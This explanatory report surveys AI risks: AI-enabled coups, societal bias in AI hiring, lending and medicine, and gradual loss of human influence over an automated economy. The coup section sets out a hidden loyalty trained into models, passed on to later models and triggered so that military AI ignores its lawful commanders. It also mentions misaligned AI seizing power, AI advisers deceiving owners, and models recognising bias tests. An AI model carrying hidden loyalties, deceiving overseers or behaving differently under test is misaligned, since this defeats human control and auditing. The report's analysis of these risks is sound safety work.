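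### One route to a coup

In the following example, the chief executive of an invented company wants to control the government. The example combines the hidden loyalties and safeguards that 80,000 Hours describes.

| Step | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lead | AI takes over the company's research, and the company pulls far ahead | Rivals catch up, or the government makes the company share access |
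| 2. Tampering | The chief executive has the AI train a hidden loyalty into the next model | Controls that let nobody change the training alone, staff who blow the whistle, or an AI that refuses to break the law |
| 3. Inheritance | The disloyal model helps to build and test its successors, and passes the loyalty on | Outside auditors examine every new model |
| 4. Sale | The army and the ministries buy the company's AI | They buy from several suppliers and keep people in key posts |
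| 5. Trigger | Military AI ignores its lawful commanders, and a small automated force takes the capital | Units with human crews fight back, or someone can still switch the systems off |
| 6. Consolidation | AI takes over from officials who refuse to serve | Other states intervene, or people refuse to cooperate and the regime still needs them |

Automating AI research removes a safeguard at step 2 that companies may not know they have. Today, a chief executive who wanted a model secretly loyal to him would need help from researchers, any of whom could tell a journalist. Once AI does the research, he might not need their help.

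Step 4 doesn't require a fully automated army, since small forces have taken over countries before. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a lethal weapon with no human in the loop by 2030. One such weapon would be far weaker than a force that could hold a capital, but at least one government would have started letting machines decide when to fire.

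A six-step plot can be more likely to succeed than it seems, because one cause can defeat several safeguards together. For example, a company with an enormous lead is also the army's only serious supplier, and has AI that no auditor can properly inspect. Suppose, using invented figures, that the plot must get past five safeguards, each of which fails 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, the plot succeeds only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Now suppose there is a 10% chance of an enormous lead, which would raise each safeguard's failure rate to 80%, and that without it the rate is about 24%. Each safeguard still fails 30% of the time on average, but the plot succeeds about 3.4% of the time, 14 times as often. Multiplying the safeguards' average failure rates can therefore understate the risk, and the size of the lead at step 1 matters so much because it can weaken all five safeguards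 at once.

The chief executive also has to trust his own AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human plotter would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because he would depend on it and have few people to keep it in check. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead and unintentionally cause an AI takeover.

### Reasons to expect power to stay spread out

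Open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, which makes a monopoly on advanced AI look unlikely. How much four months matters depends on the speed of progress. The length of cyber tasks that AI can complete was recently doubling every 4.7 months, and at that rate a model four months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would mean tasks 16 times as long. Companies also use some models internally before they release them, so the real gap may be larger than the public one. And a free model doesn't come with the computers to run it, so someone who can run a million copies can get far more work done than someone who can run ten.

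Several companies and at least two powerful states are competing, and each has good reason to stop the others from winning outright. This rivalry is probably the best protection against a single world ruler, but it does less to prevent concentration inside each competitor, where a few executives or officials could end up directing a huge AI workforce. Fear of a foreign rival can also push domestic competitors together. In the fictional scenario that 80,000 Hours uses, the US government responds to Chinese progress by merging American AI projects under one secret council, which company executives come to dominate. Similarly, 53% of the CFR respondents expected a conflict between the United States and China to concentrate AI capabilities.

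Institutions also make power harder to concentrate, since mature democracies almost never have coups and armies buy new technology slowly. Hadshar said in her interview with 80,000 Hours that slow buying worries her more than a steady pace would, because an army with no practice in vetting AI may suddenly have to rush when a rival moves first. The Manhattan Project took only four or five years once its leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb. Her warning is fair for wartime, but it doesn't show that armies will drop their checks in peacetime, and slow buying still gives auditors more time to find a hidden loyalty in an AI system.

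Hadshar also thinks power could concentrate without a coup. In the future she describes, elections continue, but the parties use biased AI from big technology companies to pick their candidates, who compete to offer the best handouts. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment. She gives these softer methods more weight than Davidson does, though both take coups seriously. Her scenario is harder to rule out than a coup because nobody ever has to break the law. It is also harder to test, since people already disagree about how much influence money and media owners have in today's democracies.

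Oil wealth often goes with authoritarian rule, because a government that can fund itself from oil has less need of its citizens. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil, which is some comfort. But Hadshar points out that oil provides only about 30% of Norway's revenue, compared with around 90% in Equatorial Guinea, so Norway may not be a good guide to a state that gets nearly all its income from AI.

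Economic size also doesn't guarantee political control. The richest people can't change a law by themselves, and a government can tax a company, break it up or arrest its directors. The East India Company governed much of India with its own army, but the British state took over its territories in 1858.

Hadshar replies that today's billionaires can only turn money into action through people, who take time to hire and may refuse. AI would do almost any task, and more money would buy more copies, so the rich could turn wealth into power much faster. In the extreme case, one company or country would outgrow everyone else. If a company started with 1% of world output and doubled its output every year, while everyone else's grew by 3% a year, it would produce half of the world's output after about seven years and 99% after about fourteen.

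In practice, 80,000 Hours thinks a country or company could gain control through growth alone only if it started with more than half of world output, gave up some of the gains from trade, and stopped its technology from spreading. Even then, other states would have years to notice and would still have their armies. Wealth by itself therefore looks like a slow and visible route to control. It becomes more dangerous if its owner also buys the government's AI suppliers or the main sources of news.

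### Why ordinary mitigations might do little

The Delphi panel estimated an 11% chance that power centralization would cause a catastrophe even with cost-effective mitigations. One expert explained that such measures "target safety, not competition". For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon doesn't change who owns the chatbot. A perfectly safe model might concentrate power faster, because more customers would trust it.

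Saeri and colleagues attribute much of the remaining risk to market structure. The largest companies can spread the enormous cost of computing power over more customers. Companies with the best models can use them to build better ones, and they spend their profits on political influence that protects those profits. Competition law could break this cycle, but enforcement is slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge decided on remedies in September 2025, almost exactly the five years that the panel's forecast covered.

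Saeri and colleagues also warn that the safeguards provided by AI developers and governments, which the panel held most responsible, could weaken at the same time, because competition gives companies a reason to press for weaker rules. Companies may not make up for weaker rules voluntarily. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge with the Delphi ratings, and finds that the companies are no more likely to acknowledge the risks experts consider most severe than other risks.

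This pessimism applies more to market dominance and regulatory capture than to coups. Technical work can do a lot to address hidden loyalties, and 80,000 Hours considers audits and tighter security inside AI companies quite tractable. It counts extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, though it ranks AI takeover first. 80,000 Hours found only a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration, and as of September 2025 it knew of just one public grant programme for this work, worth $4 million.

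## Societal bias in AI systems

Unlike fraud or a coup, societal bias usually doesn't require anyone to intend it, because an AI system can treat some groups worse than others while doing the job its owner bought it for. The Delphi study's two entries for bias cover three different harms.

*Unfair discrimination* means that AI treats people worse because of their race, sex or another sensitive characteristic, for example by turning down their loan applications. *Misrepresentation* means that AI portrays a group in a false or stereotyped way. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Zack and colleagues in which GPT-4 wrote descriptions of invented patients and made too many of them Black when the illness was stereotypically linked to Black people. *Unequal performance* means that AI works less well for some groups,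 as when a speech recogniser makes more errors with one accent than with others.

These harms can occur separately. A lender whose model predicts repayment equally well for two groups would still discriminate if it required a higher score from one of them. One harm can also lead to another. Medical students who train on stereotyped cases may later miss a diagnosis in a patient who doesn't fit the stereotype. Docking and colleagues examined 36,000 patient cases and found that two newer models that reason before they answer, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, still frequently repeated racial and gender stereotypes.

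### How bias gets into a system and spreads

Bias often starts with past decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants by how they played online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the gameplay of at least 50 people who already did the job. If a client had mostly hired one kind of person, the model could learn to prefer applicants who played like them, even if it had no data on anyone's race.

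A system can also be designed to predict the wrong thing. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* discusses an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm scored the Black patients as healthier. It could have predicted costs perfectly and still been unfair. Inputs can also act as stand-ins for race. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, an address reveals a lot about a person's race, even after the race column is deleted from the data.

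Pymetrics normally recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, so even a small difference between two groups' scores could lead to a large difference in how often they were recommended if many people scored close to 0.5. Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read, so a "do not recommend" usually meant rejection without human review.

Finally, a system's decisions shape the data it learns from next. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records show 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other. Software that sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime will choose the first. The patrols find another 50 crimes there, and police record none in the second district because nobody is patrolling it. The records now show 110 crimes against 40, which seems to confirm that the first district has more crime.

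Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use a mathematical model to prove why such a loop can send police back to the same places whatever the true crime rate. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but don't stop it. The remedy is to give less weight to crimes that patrols find in places where the software was more likely to send them. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes a similar loop in hiring, where the people a tool helps to select become training examples for its next version. Banks have a harder problem, because they never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid.

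### One vendor, many employers

A job applicant rejected by a prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, but that may not help someone rejected by biased software if other employers use it too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes how one firm after another rejected Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and lowered his score because of it.

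Few institutions can afford to build their own systems, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out, so many buy from the same suppliers. By May 2023 a single vendor, HireVue, served more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies. Systems from different suppliers can also share training data or an underlying model, and *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that such systems will tend to reject the same people.

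The pymetrics data, about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, show this happening. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The models rejected about 42% of applications, so four independent decisions would all be rejections only about 3% of the time (0.418⁴). Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, compared with about 0.02% if the decisions were independent. These comparisons are rough because some positions were more selective than others, but Bommasani and colleagues accounted for that and still found more applicants rejected from every position than chance would produce.

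When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But applicants would have to apply for 25 positions to bring their chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Repeated rejection isn't necessarily unfair, since someone who lacks a skill should expect similar answers from every employer. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with a field experiment in which the decisions of 108 large companies did look independent. But the experimenters had made their fictitious applicants equally appealing, so the experiment can't show how often employers would agree about real people, who differ in ability. The pymetrics study also didn't test whether the games predict how well people do the job. If they don't, some people are repeatedly rejected for reasons unrelated to how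 well they would do the work.

### Why no system can be fair in every way

Even with accurate records, a system usually can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness. Suppose a lender uses a test to predict who would default on a loan. In each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of the people the test flags would default (its *precision*), and the test misses 40% of those who would default (its *miss rate*). The groups differ only in how many people would default.

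| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| – flagged correctly | 30 | 12 |
| – missed | 20 | 8 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| – flagged wrongly | 20 | 8 |
| – cleared correctly | 30 | 72 |
| Precision | 30 of 50 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| Miss rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 20 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

The *false positive rate* is the share of reliable borrowers whom the test flags anyway. A reliable borrower in Group 1 is four times as likely to lose the loan as one in Group 2. The lender is right that a flag means the same thing in both groups, but the test's mistakes still harm borrowers in Group 1 more.

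Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula, in which *p* is the share of true cases in a group:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but a different *p*, their false positive rates must differ. The lender could lower Group 1's false positive rate to 10%, but only by changing that group's precision or miss rate. If the miss rate stayed at 40%, precision in Group 1 would have to rise to 86%, so a flag would predict default more reliably in Group 1 than in Group 2. If precision stayed at 60%, the test would miss 85% of the defaulters in Group 1.

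Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that express a probability. They consider three fairness conditions. A score of 30%, for example, should mean a 30% chance of the predicted outcome in each group. People who turn out to have that outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who turn out not to. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. Even meeting them approximately requires coming close to one of those situations. The theorem also applies to human judges and loan officers.

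These results explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk score. The developer replied that high-risk scores were equally precise for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, the formula would give Black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

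Some gaps between groups are avoidable despite the theorem. The theorem assumes the true outcomes are known, but records of "reoffending" usually count new arrests, so a group that police watch more closely will seem to reoffend more than it does. Better information about each person can also reduce mistakes in both groups. Some trade-off will usually remain, and deciding which mistakes matter most is a moral question.

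### What recent tests of language models found

Researchers often test a language model for bias by changing one detail in an otherwise identical application. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had each of 14 models judge 24,024 pairs of fictitious job applicants, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called back applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often, a larger gap than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found at large American companies. Models from 2024 onwards either showed no clear gap or favoured applicants with Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Most of them also favoured women.

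Pay estimates, by contrast, favored men. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) created male and female versions of 2,484 anonymous résumés, and five models estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Part of the gap came from differences in wording, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones.

Five newer models did better in tests of hiring, lending and medical triage. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, changed only the applicants' names and found no statistically reliable difference in any of 36 planned comparisons. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured. When asked, the models also recognized obvious bias tests at least 89% of the time, so good results on those tests may not carry over to real work. Vohra and Ravikiran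 therefore disguised some of the tests and again found no penalty for minority applicants, but the disguised lending and triage tests were not sensitive enough to rule out a penalty as large as earlier research had reported.

A name may also be too weak a signal to reveal bias. In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues took 8,373 real mortgage applications from minority neighbourhoods and made a copy of each, set in a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Three of four small open-weight models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York State and 34.0% of the matched copies. The fourth model made almost the same decisions for both versions but gave more reasons for refusing the minority-neighbourhood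 one, which leaves those applicants more to fix before they reapply. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood didn't reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it.

These results are better evidence of what could go wrong than of what lenders do today. The researchers gave the models the percentage of each neighbourhood's residents who belonged to minorities, which a lender could leave out, and the models were far weaker than the best ones now available. But Llama-3.1-8B also favoured Black names more strongly than any other model in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues. A model can evidently favour a group in one task and penalise it in another, so a good result in one test is weak evidence of how the model will do in another.

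In medicine, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, according to its *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). With the medical details unchanged, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over the older GPT-4o. Chinese models can show bias too. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three and found that one of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

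### How high bias should rank

The main argument for ranking bias high is that it already affects people. American regulators look for "adverse impact", where one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Overall, hiring software from pymetrics passed this test, recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about 11% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Equal recommendation rates in those positions would have meant 11,513 more recommendations for Black applicants. The disparities arose even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. The true numbers could be higher or lower, because only about 40% of applicants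 stated their race.

People harmed by bias also have few ways to fight it. Applicants often don't know that software rejected them, let alone why. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues complained that the list of people at risk focused on those who use AI, when the most vulnerable person is the one denied a loan. Courts may help. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software is used by most of the largest American companies, must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023, but employers can largely decide whether the law covers them. The city's guidance also lets vendors combine data from many employers, which hid the gaps at pymetrics.

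Small disparities in how AI treats different groups can affect many people when many institutions use it. American lenders reported about 10 million home loan applications in 2023. If 2 million of them came from minority neighbourhoods, and AI raised the refusal rate there by one percentage point, lenders would refuse 20,000 more applications a year.

Bias looks less worrying by other criteria. It rarely kills many people at once, although biased medical advice could cause deaths that nobody traces to it. It is also easier to find in software than in people, because an auditor can give a model the same application a thousand times under different names, which would be impractical with a human manager. The shift since 2023 reported by Gao and colleagues suggests that developers can change a model's bias, though several models are now biased in the opposite direction. Because of the fairness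 trade-off, correcting one gap can create another.

Human decisions are biased too. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. In 2023, American lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of white applicants for one common type of home loan, and such gaps remain after accounting for income and credit score. The ranking of societal bias should therefore depend on how much bias AI adds or removes compared with the people it replaces. A model with half the bias of the average loan officer would be an improvement, unless so many banks used it that the people it wrongly refused could not borrow elsewhere.

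### When a state targets a minority

One expert on the same Delphi panel argued that governments already choose to discriminate with AI, and named Palestine and the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, as cases of severe harm.

If officials order software to pick out members of a minority for detention, this is misuse, because they intend the harm and the AI does what they ask. It is power concentration if the aim is to keep the rulers in power. If a police force buys a face-recognition system that happens to misidentify members of a minority more often, the harm is bias. A case where a government knows about the errors and uses the system anyway is harder to classify. The expert counted this as intentional discrimination, even if nobody intends each wrongful arrest.

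The cases differ in what would happen if engineers made the system more accurate. The police force with a faulty system would jail fewer innocent people, but a government that wants to round up a minority would only persecute it more efficiently, so fairer error rates don't remedy misuse.

The ranking of societal bias depends heavily on whether state persecution counts as bias or misuse. If it counts as bias, the risk includes mass detention and killing. Otherwise, bias consists mostly of lost jobs, refused loans and worse medical care. The Delphi definition of discrimination didn't mention intent, so experts may have rated different things.

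### What deaths and dollars leave out

Bias tends to rank lower on a severity scale based on deaths and dollars, because much of its harm comes from moving opportunities from one person to another. Suppose 100,000 people miss out on jobs because of biased software, each losing $10,000 a year in extra pay, and the jobs go to 100,000 others who gain the same amount. The losses total $1 billion a year, which is "severe" on the Delphi scale. If the gains are also counted, the measured harm is zero, even though the decisions are just as unfair.

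The Delphi scale partly allows for this with its separate column for unequal treatment. Its financial column can also raise the severity rating for bias. The expert who mentioned the Uyghurs expected at least 100 deaths over five years even with mitigations, which is rated "severe". But the same expert's estimate of $20 billion a year in damage comes to $100 billion over five years, which is rated "catastrophic", the same level as a pandemic that kills millions.

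## Automated capitalism and the loss of human influence over the economy

In automated capitalism, no company can preserve human influence over the economy on its own, because a company that puts people first loses business to rivals that don't. By contrast, an employer that finds its hiring software is biased can fix the problem itself by buying better software.

"Automated capitalism" is not a standard term, and writers use different names for similar ideas. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call it the "economic displacement of humans". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) has a section on the "automated economy", which is largely about mass unemployment and people's dependence on whoever owns the AI. *Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a hypothetical form of capital that no longer needs humanity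 to function. The programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick uses the most similar title, *Extinction-level capitalism*, but worries mainly that AI will concentrate capital and weaken democracy. An expert who calls the automated economy a top risk could therefore mean lost jobs, rule by the rich, or automated capitalism itself, an economy that nobody controls.

### An economy that serves its own growth

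*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives an example of how people could start to lose influence over the economy. A steel company's software requests iron ore quotes from several suppliers. Automated suppliers reply within seconds and human ones within hours, so the software learns to buy from the automated ones. Nobody decided to exclude people, but human suppliers now have to automate or lose the business, and their own suppliers soon face the same choice.

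If this continues, AI makes most decisions about buying, hiring and investment, and automated companies sell mostly to one another. In this scenario, no one acts maliciously and no AI rebels. Output may grow quickly, but companies produce more because they have to expand to survive, and people want less and less of what those companies make.

Unemployment and the loss of human influence over the economy can occur separately. If nobody in a country had a job, the citizens would still control the economy if they owned its automated companies and could make them close a mine that poisons a river. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes management software that hires people through their phones and tells them which 47 boxes to move and by which route. Everyone in a country could also have a job like this while no human had any influence over what its companies did.

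The earlier example of the shareholders and the groundwater is automated capitalism rather than power concentration if the owners could not close the mine without losing the company to its competitors. A real economy could move from power concentration to automated capitalism, with a few rich owners in control at first and later only nominally so.

### How the idea developed

Critch and Krueger trace the worry to a 1951 lecture by the computing pioneer Alan Turing. In their own version, they argue that people can influence an economy that depends on them, but would have nothing to bargain with if machines could maintain and expand an economy by themselves.

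Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) gave the scenario one of its best-known names and illustrated it with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with AI, and each change raises profits. A fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. In the end, the batteries power trucks that carry raw materials between automated companies, and no person's wishes play any part in the business.

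Alexander doubted parts of his own story. He imagined one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade forever without a human customer, but nobody has a reason to pay for such a loop, so it would have to form by accident. He also considered a long series of companies, each serving the next slightly badly. To use invented numbers, if each of a hundred companies fulfilled 99% of what the next one wanted, the human customer at the end would get only about 37% of what they wanted (0.99¹⁰⁰). Alexander didn't expect any of this to happen, because he thought superintelligent AI would transform the world before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

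The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, was more worried about measurement. AI that learns by trial and error gets better at whatever people can easily measure. A company can measure its profit more easily than whether its products improve customers' lives. In Christiano's story, investors own shares in more and more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that they have succeeded. People might never agree that anything had gone wrong, since for a while they really would be getting richer. The first half of the story involves no sudden rebellion, but Christiano presents it as what happens if researchers fail at the technical problem of aligning AI with people's intentions.

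Critch told the production-web story in three versions in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In one version, companies automate their managers first, and in another they start with their engineers. In the third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. All three end in human extinction, because competition pushes companies in the same direction whoever automates first.

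Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop one walker. He argues that, similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI may achieve little unless the competition eases.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, turned these stories into a general argument in 2025. It makes six claims:

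1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
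5. Problems in one system spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually perhaps even to feed themselves.

*Position*, the conference version of the paper, emphasises that AI systems would not need to coordinate or seek power for this to happen.

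### From lost wages to permanent loss

The argument depends on people first losing their wages, then their political influence, and finally any chance of getting it back.

If AI could do an hour of someone's work for 50 cents, employers would have little reason to pay a person more than that. The usual reply is that people would still find some work because of comparative advantage. Even if machines were better at everything, companies would gain most by using them where their advantage is greatest and leaving other tasks to people. But that work might not pay enough to live on, especially if companies can cheaply build more machines. Mass loss of wages is therefore plausible if AI and robots can do nearly every job.

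The link from wages to political influence is weaker. Governments do depend on workers. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes bring in roughly five sixths of federal revenue. A government that got its money from a few automated companies would have more reason to please them, much as some oil states can neglect their citizens. But most pensioners don't work, and politicians still take great care not to upset them, because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still need workers, and that most workers have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves. No country has yet had a population in which almost everyone lives without working.

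The hardest claim to establish is that humans would lose their influence permanently. In spring 2020, governments closed much of the world's economy within weeks because of a virus, so states can override markets when enough people feel threatened. But they relied on human police and officials, and many countries acted at about the same time. In Critch's third version, governments cannot shut down the automated companies without a civil war, because so many people depend on them to survive. Before that point, a country can still change course if its citizens accept the hardship. The loss becomes permanent only if people fail to act for years, either because they don't see the danger or because no country wants to be the first to slow down.

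### Two firms in competition

A simple example shows how competition could push people out of management. Two companies each have half of a market. One is automated and spends $100 million a year on production. The other keeps human managers, which raises its costs by 5%, so it spends $105 million to make the same amount. Each company sells its goods for $105 million a year. The human-managed company breaks even and stays the same size, while the automated one makes $5 million, reinvests all of it and grows by 5% a year. Demand grows fast enough to keep the price steady.

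human-managed share after *t* years = 1 / (1 + 1.05ᵗ)

| Years | Human-managed company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 38% | 62% |
| 20 | 27% | 73% |
| 50 | 8% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 99.2% |

The human-managed company never shrinks, but it becomes a tiny part of a much larger market. How fast this happens depends heavily on how much its managers cost. With a 5% penalty, its share falls to a tenth after 45 years. With a 1% penalty this takes about 220 years, and with a 20% penalty it takes only 12.

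The result depends on the automated company reinvesting everything it saves. If it paid the $5 million to its shareholders instead, it would stop growing and each company would keep half the market. A tax that took the $5 million would have the same effect. The human-managed company could also grow if investors gave it new money, or if some customers paid extra for its goods, as they do for organic food.

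Even when the automated company wins, people lose only their jobs as managers, and its shareholders may still be able to tell it what to do. People would lose control as well only if human ownership were also a handicap, and *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that it would be. A company that pays its profits to households would probably lose to one that can reinvest everything because it has no real owners or belongs to other companies. If two fully automated companies started at the same size and could each grow by 5% a year, but one paid all of that growth to its owners, that company would have 8% of the market after 50 years.

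Someone would have to start a company that never pays anybody, and investors have little reason to fund one. Some successful companies go decades without paying a dividend, but their shareholders accept this because they can sell their shares at a profit or elect a new board. Automated capitalism requires those rights to become ineffective, and competition between companies doesn't by itself explain why they would.

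### American incomes and jobs in 2026

American workers are getting a smaller share of the country's income, as the scenario would predict for its early years. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total earned from production in the country, in the third quarter of 2026. This puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also reports a record low. The Bureau uses a different measure, which includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, so the gap between the two figures does not show a three-point fall in one quarter.

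Workers' pay can rise even as their share of national income falls. If a country's income grows from $100 to $110 and its workers' pay from $51 to $54.60, they earn 7% more, but their share falls from 51% to 49.6%. International Business Times makes the same point about the American figures, which reflect profits growing much faster than pay.

AI also cannot have started the decline. Workers' share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr, reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Sunil (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low*, attributes the decline to automation, globalisation and weaker unions. Automation here includes decades of ordinary machines and software.

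If AI were already replacing workers throughout the economy, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) describes a "productivity boom" in which output is growing faster than wages. But output per hour can rise quickly for other reasons, as it did in the late 1990s, when American companies invested heavily in computers and the internet.

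The job figures point more directly to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from companies not hiring, so it may not show up in unemployment figures. But the estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued, and in April 2023 ChatGPT was less than five months old, too new to have had much effect on office employment.

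Comparing graduates gives better evidence than national totals. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that for new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks this strengthens the case that AI played a role, but does not rule out the hiring slump at technology companies as another cause. The two causes are hard to separate because computer science graduates are exposed to both.

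Even if AI caused all of these changes, they would show that workers are losing income, not that people are losing control of companies. The profits still go to shareholders, and consumer spending still accounts for about two thirds of American output. It would be more worrying if consumer spending's share of output fell for many years while automated companies bought more and more from one another.

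### Who could keep the economy serving people

Companies have human owners, and most of those owners can vote. Alexander expected the final shareholders always to be people, because however many companies own one another, a person must have put in the first money. Christiano's story suggests that ownership could become meaningless if AI advisers deceive the owners, but that again requires misaligned AI. A more immediate problem is that most people own very little. The richest tenth of American households hold close to nine tenths of household-owned shares, so power would be concentrated if only shareholders had influence. Votes are distributed much more equally than shares, so elections protect most people better.

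Consumers also direct production, because companies go bankrupt if nobody buys what they make. This works only while consumers have money. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* argues that if people received minimal wages and no profits, demand would come almost entirely from companies investing in their own growth. Economic growth wouldn't necessarily solve this. Alexander pointed out that an economy could grow so much faster than the population that companies would struggle to find anything useful to do for the same few billion people, and might end up shipping them glacier water from Pluto. That would be wasteful, but consumers who could order the water would still have influence over the economy.

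Governments could tax automated companies and give everyone a share of the money. In the example of the two firms, a tax on the automated company's savings stopped it from taking over the market. But countries compete too, and Christiano expects those that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. Some automated companies might also be hard to tax. Alexander imagined a ride-hailing service that runs on whatever computers people rent to it. A government could arrest the programmer, but to close the service it would have to arrest every driver and passenger.

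Countries can limit this kind of competition when they want to. In 2021, more than 130 agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies, although American companies later won exemptions from much of it. But redistribution protects people's incomes better than their influence, because someone who lives on a government payment funded by automated companies has little power to object to what those companies do.

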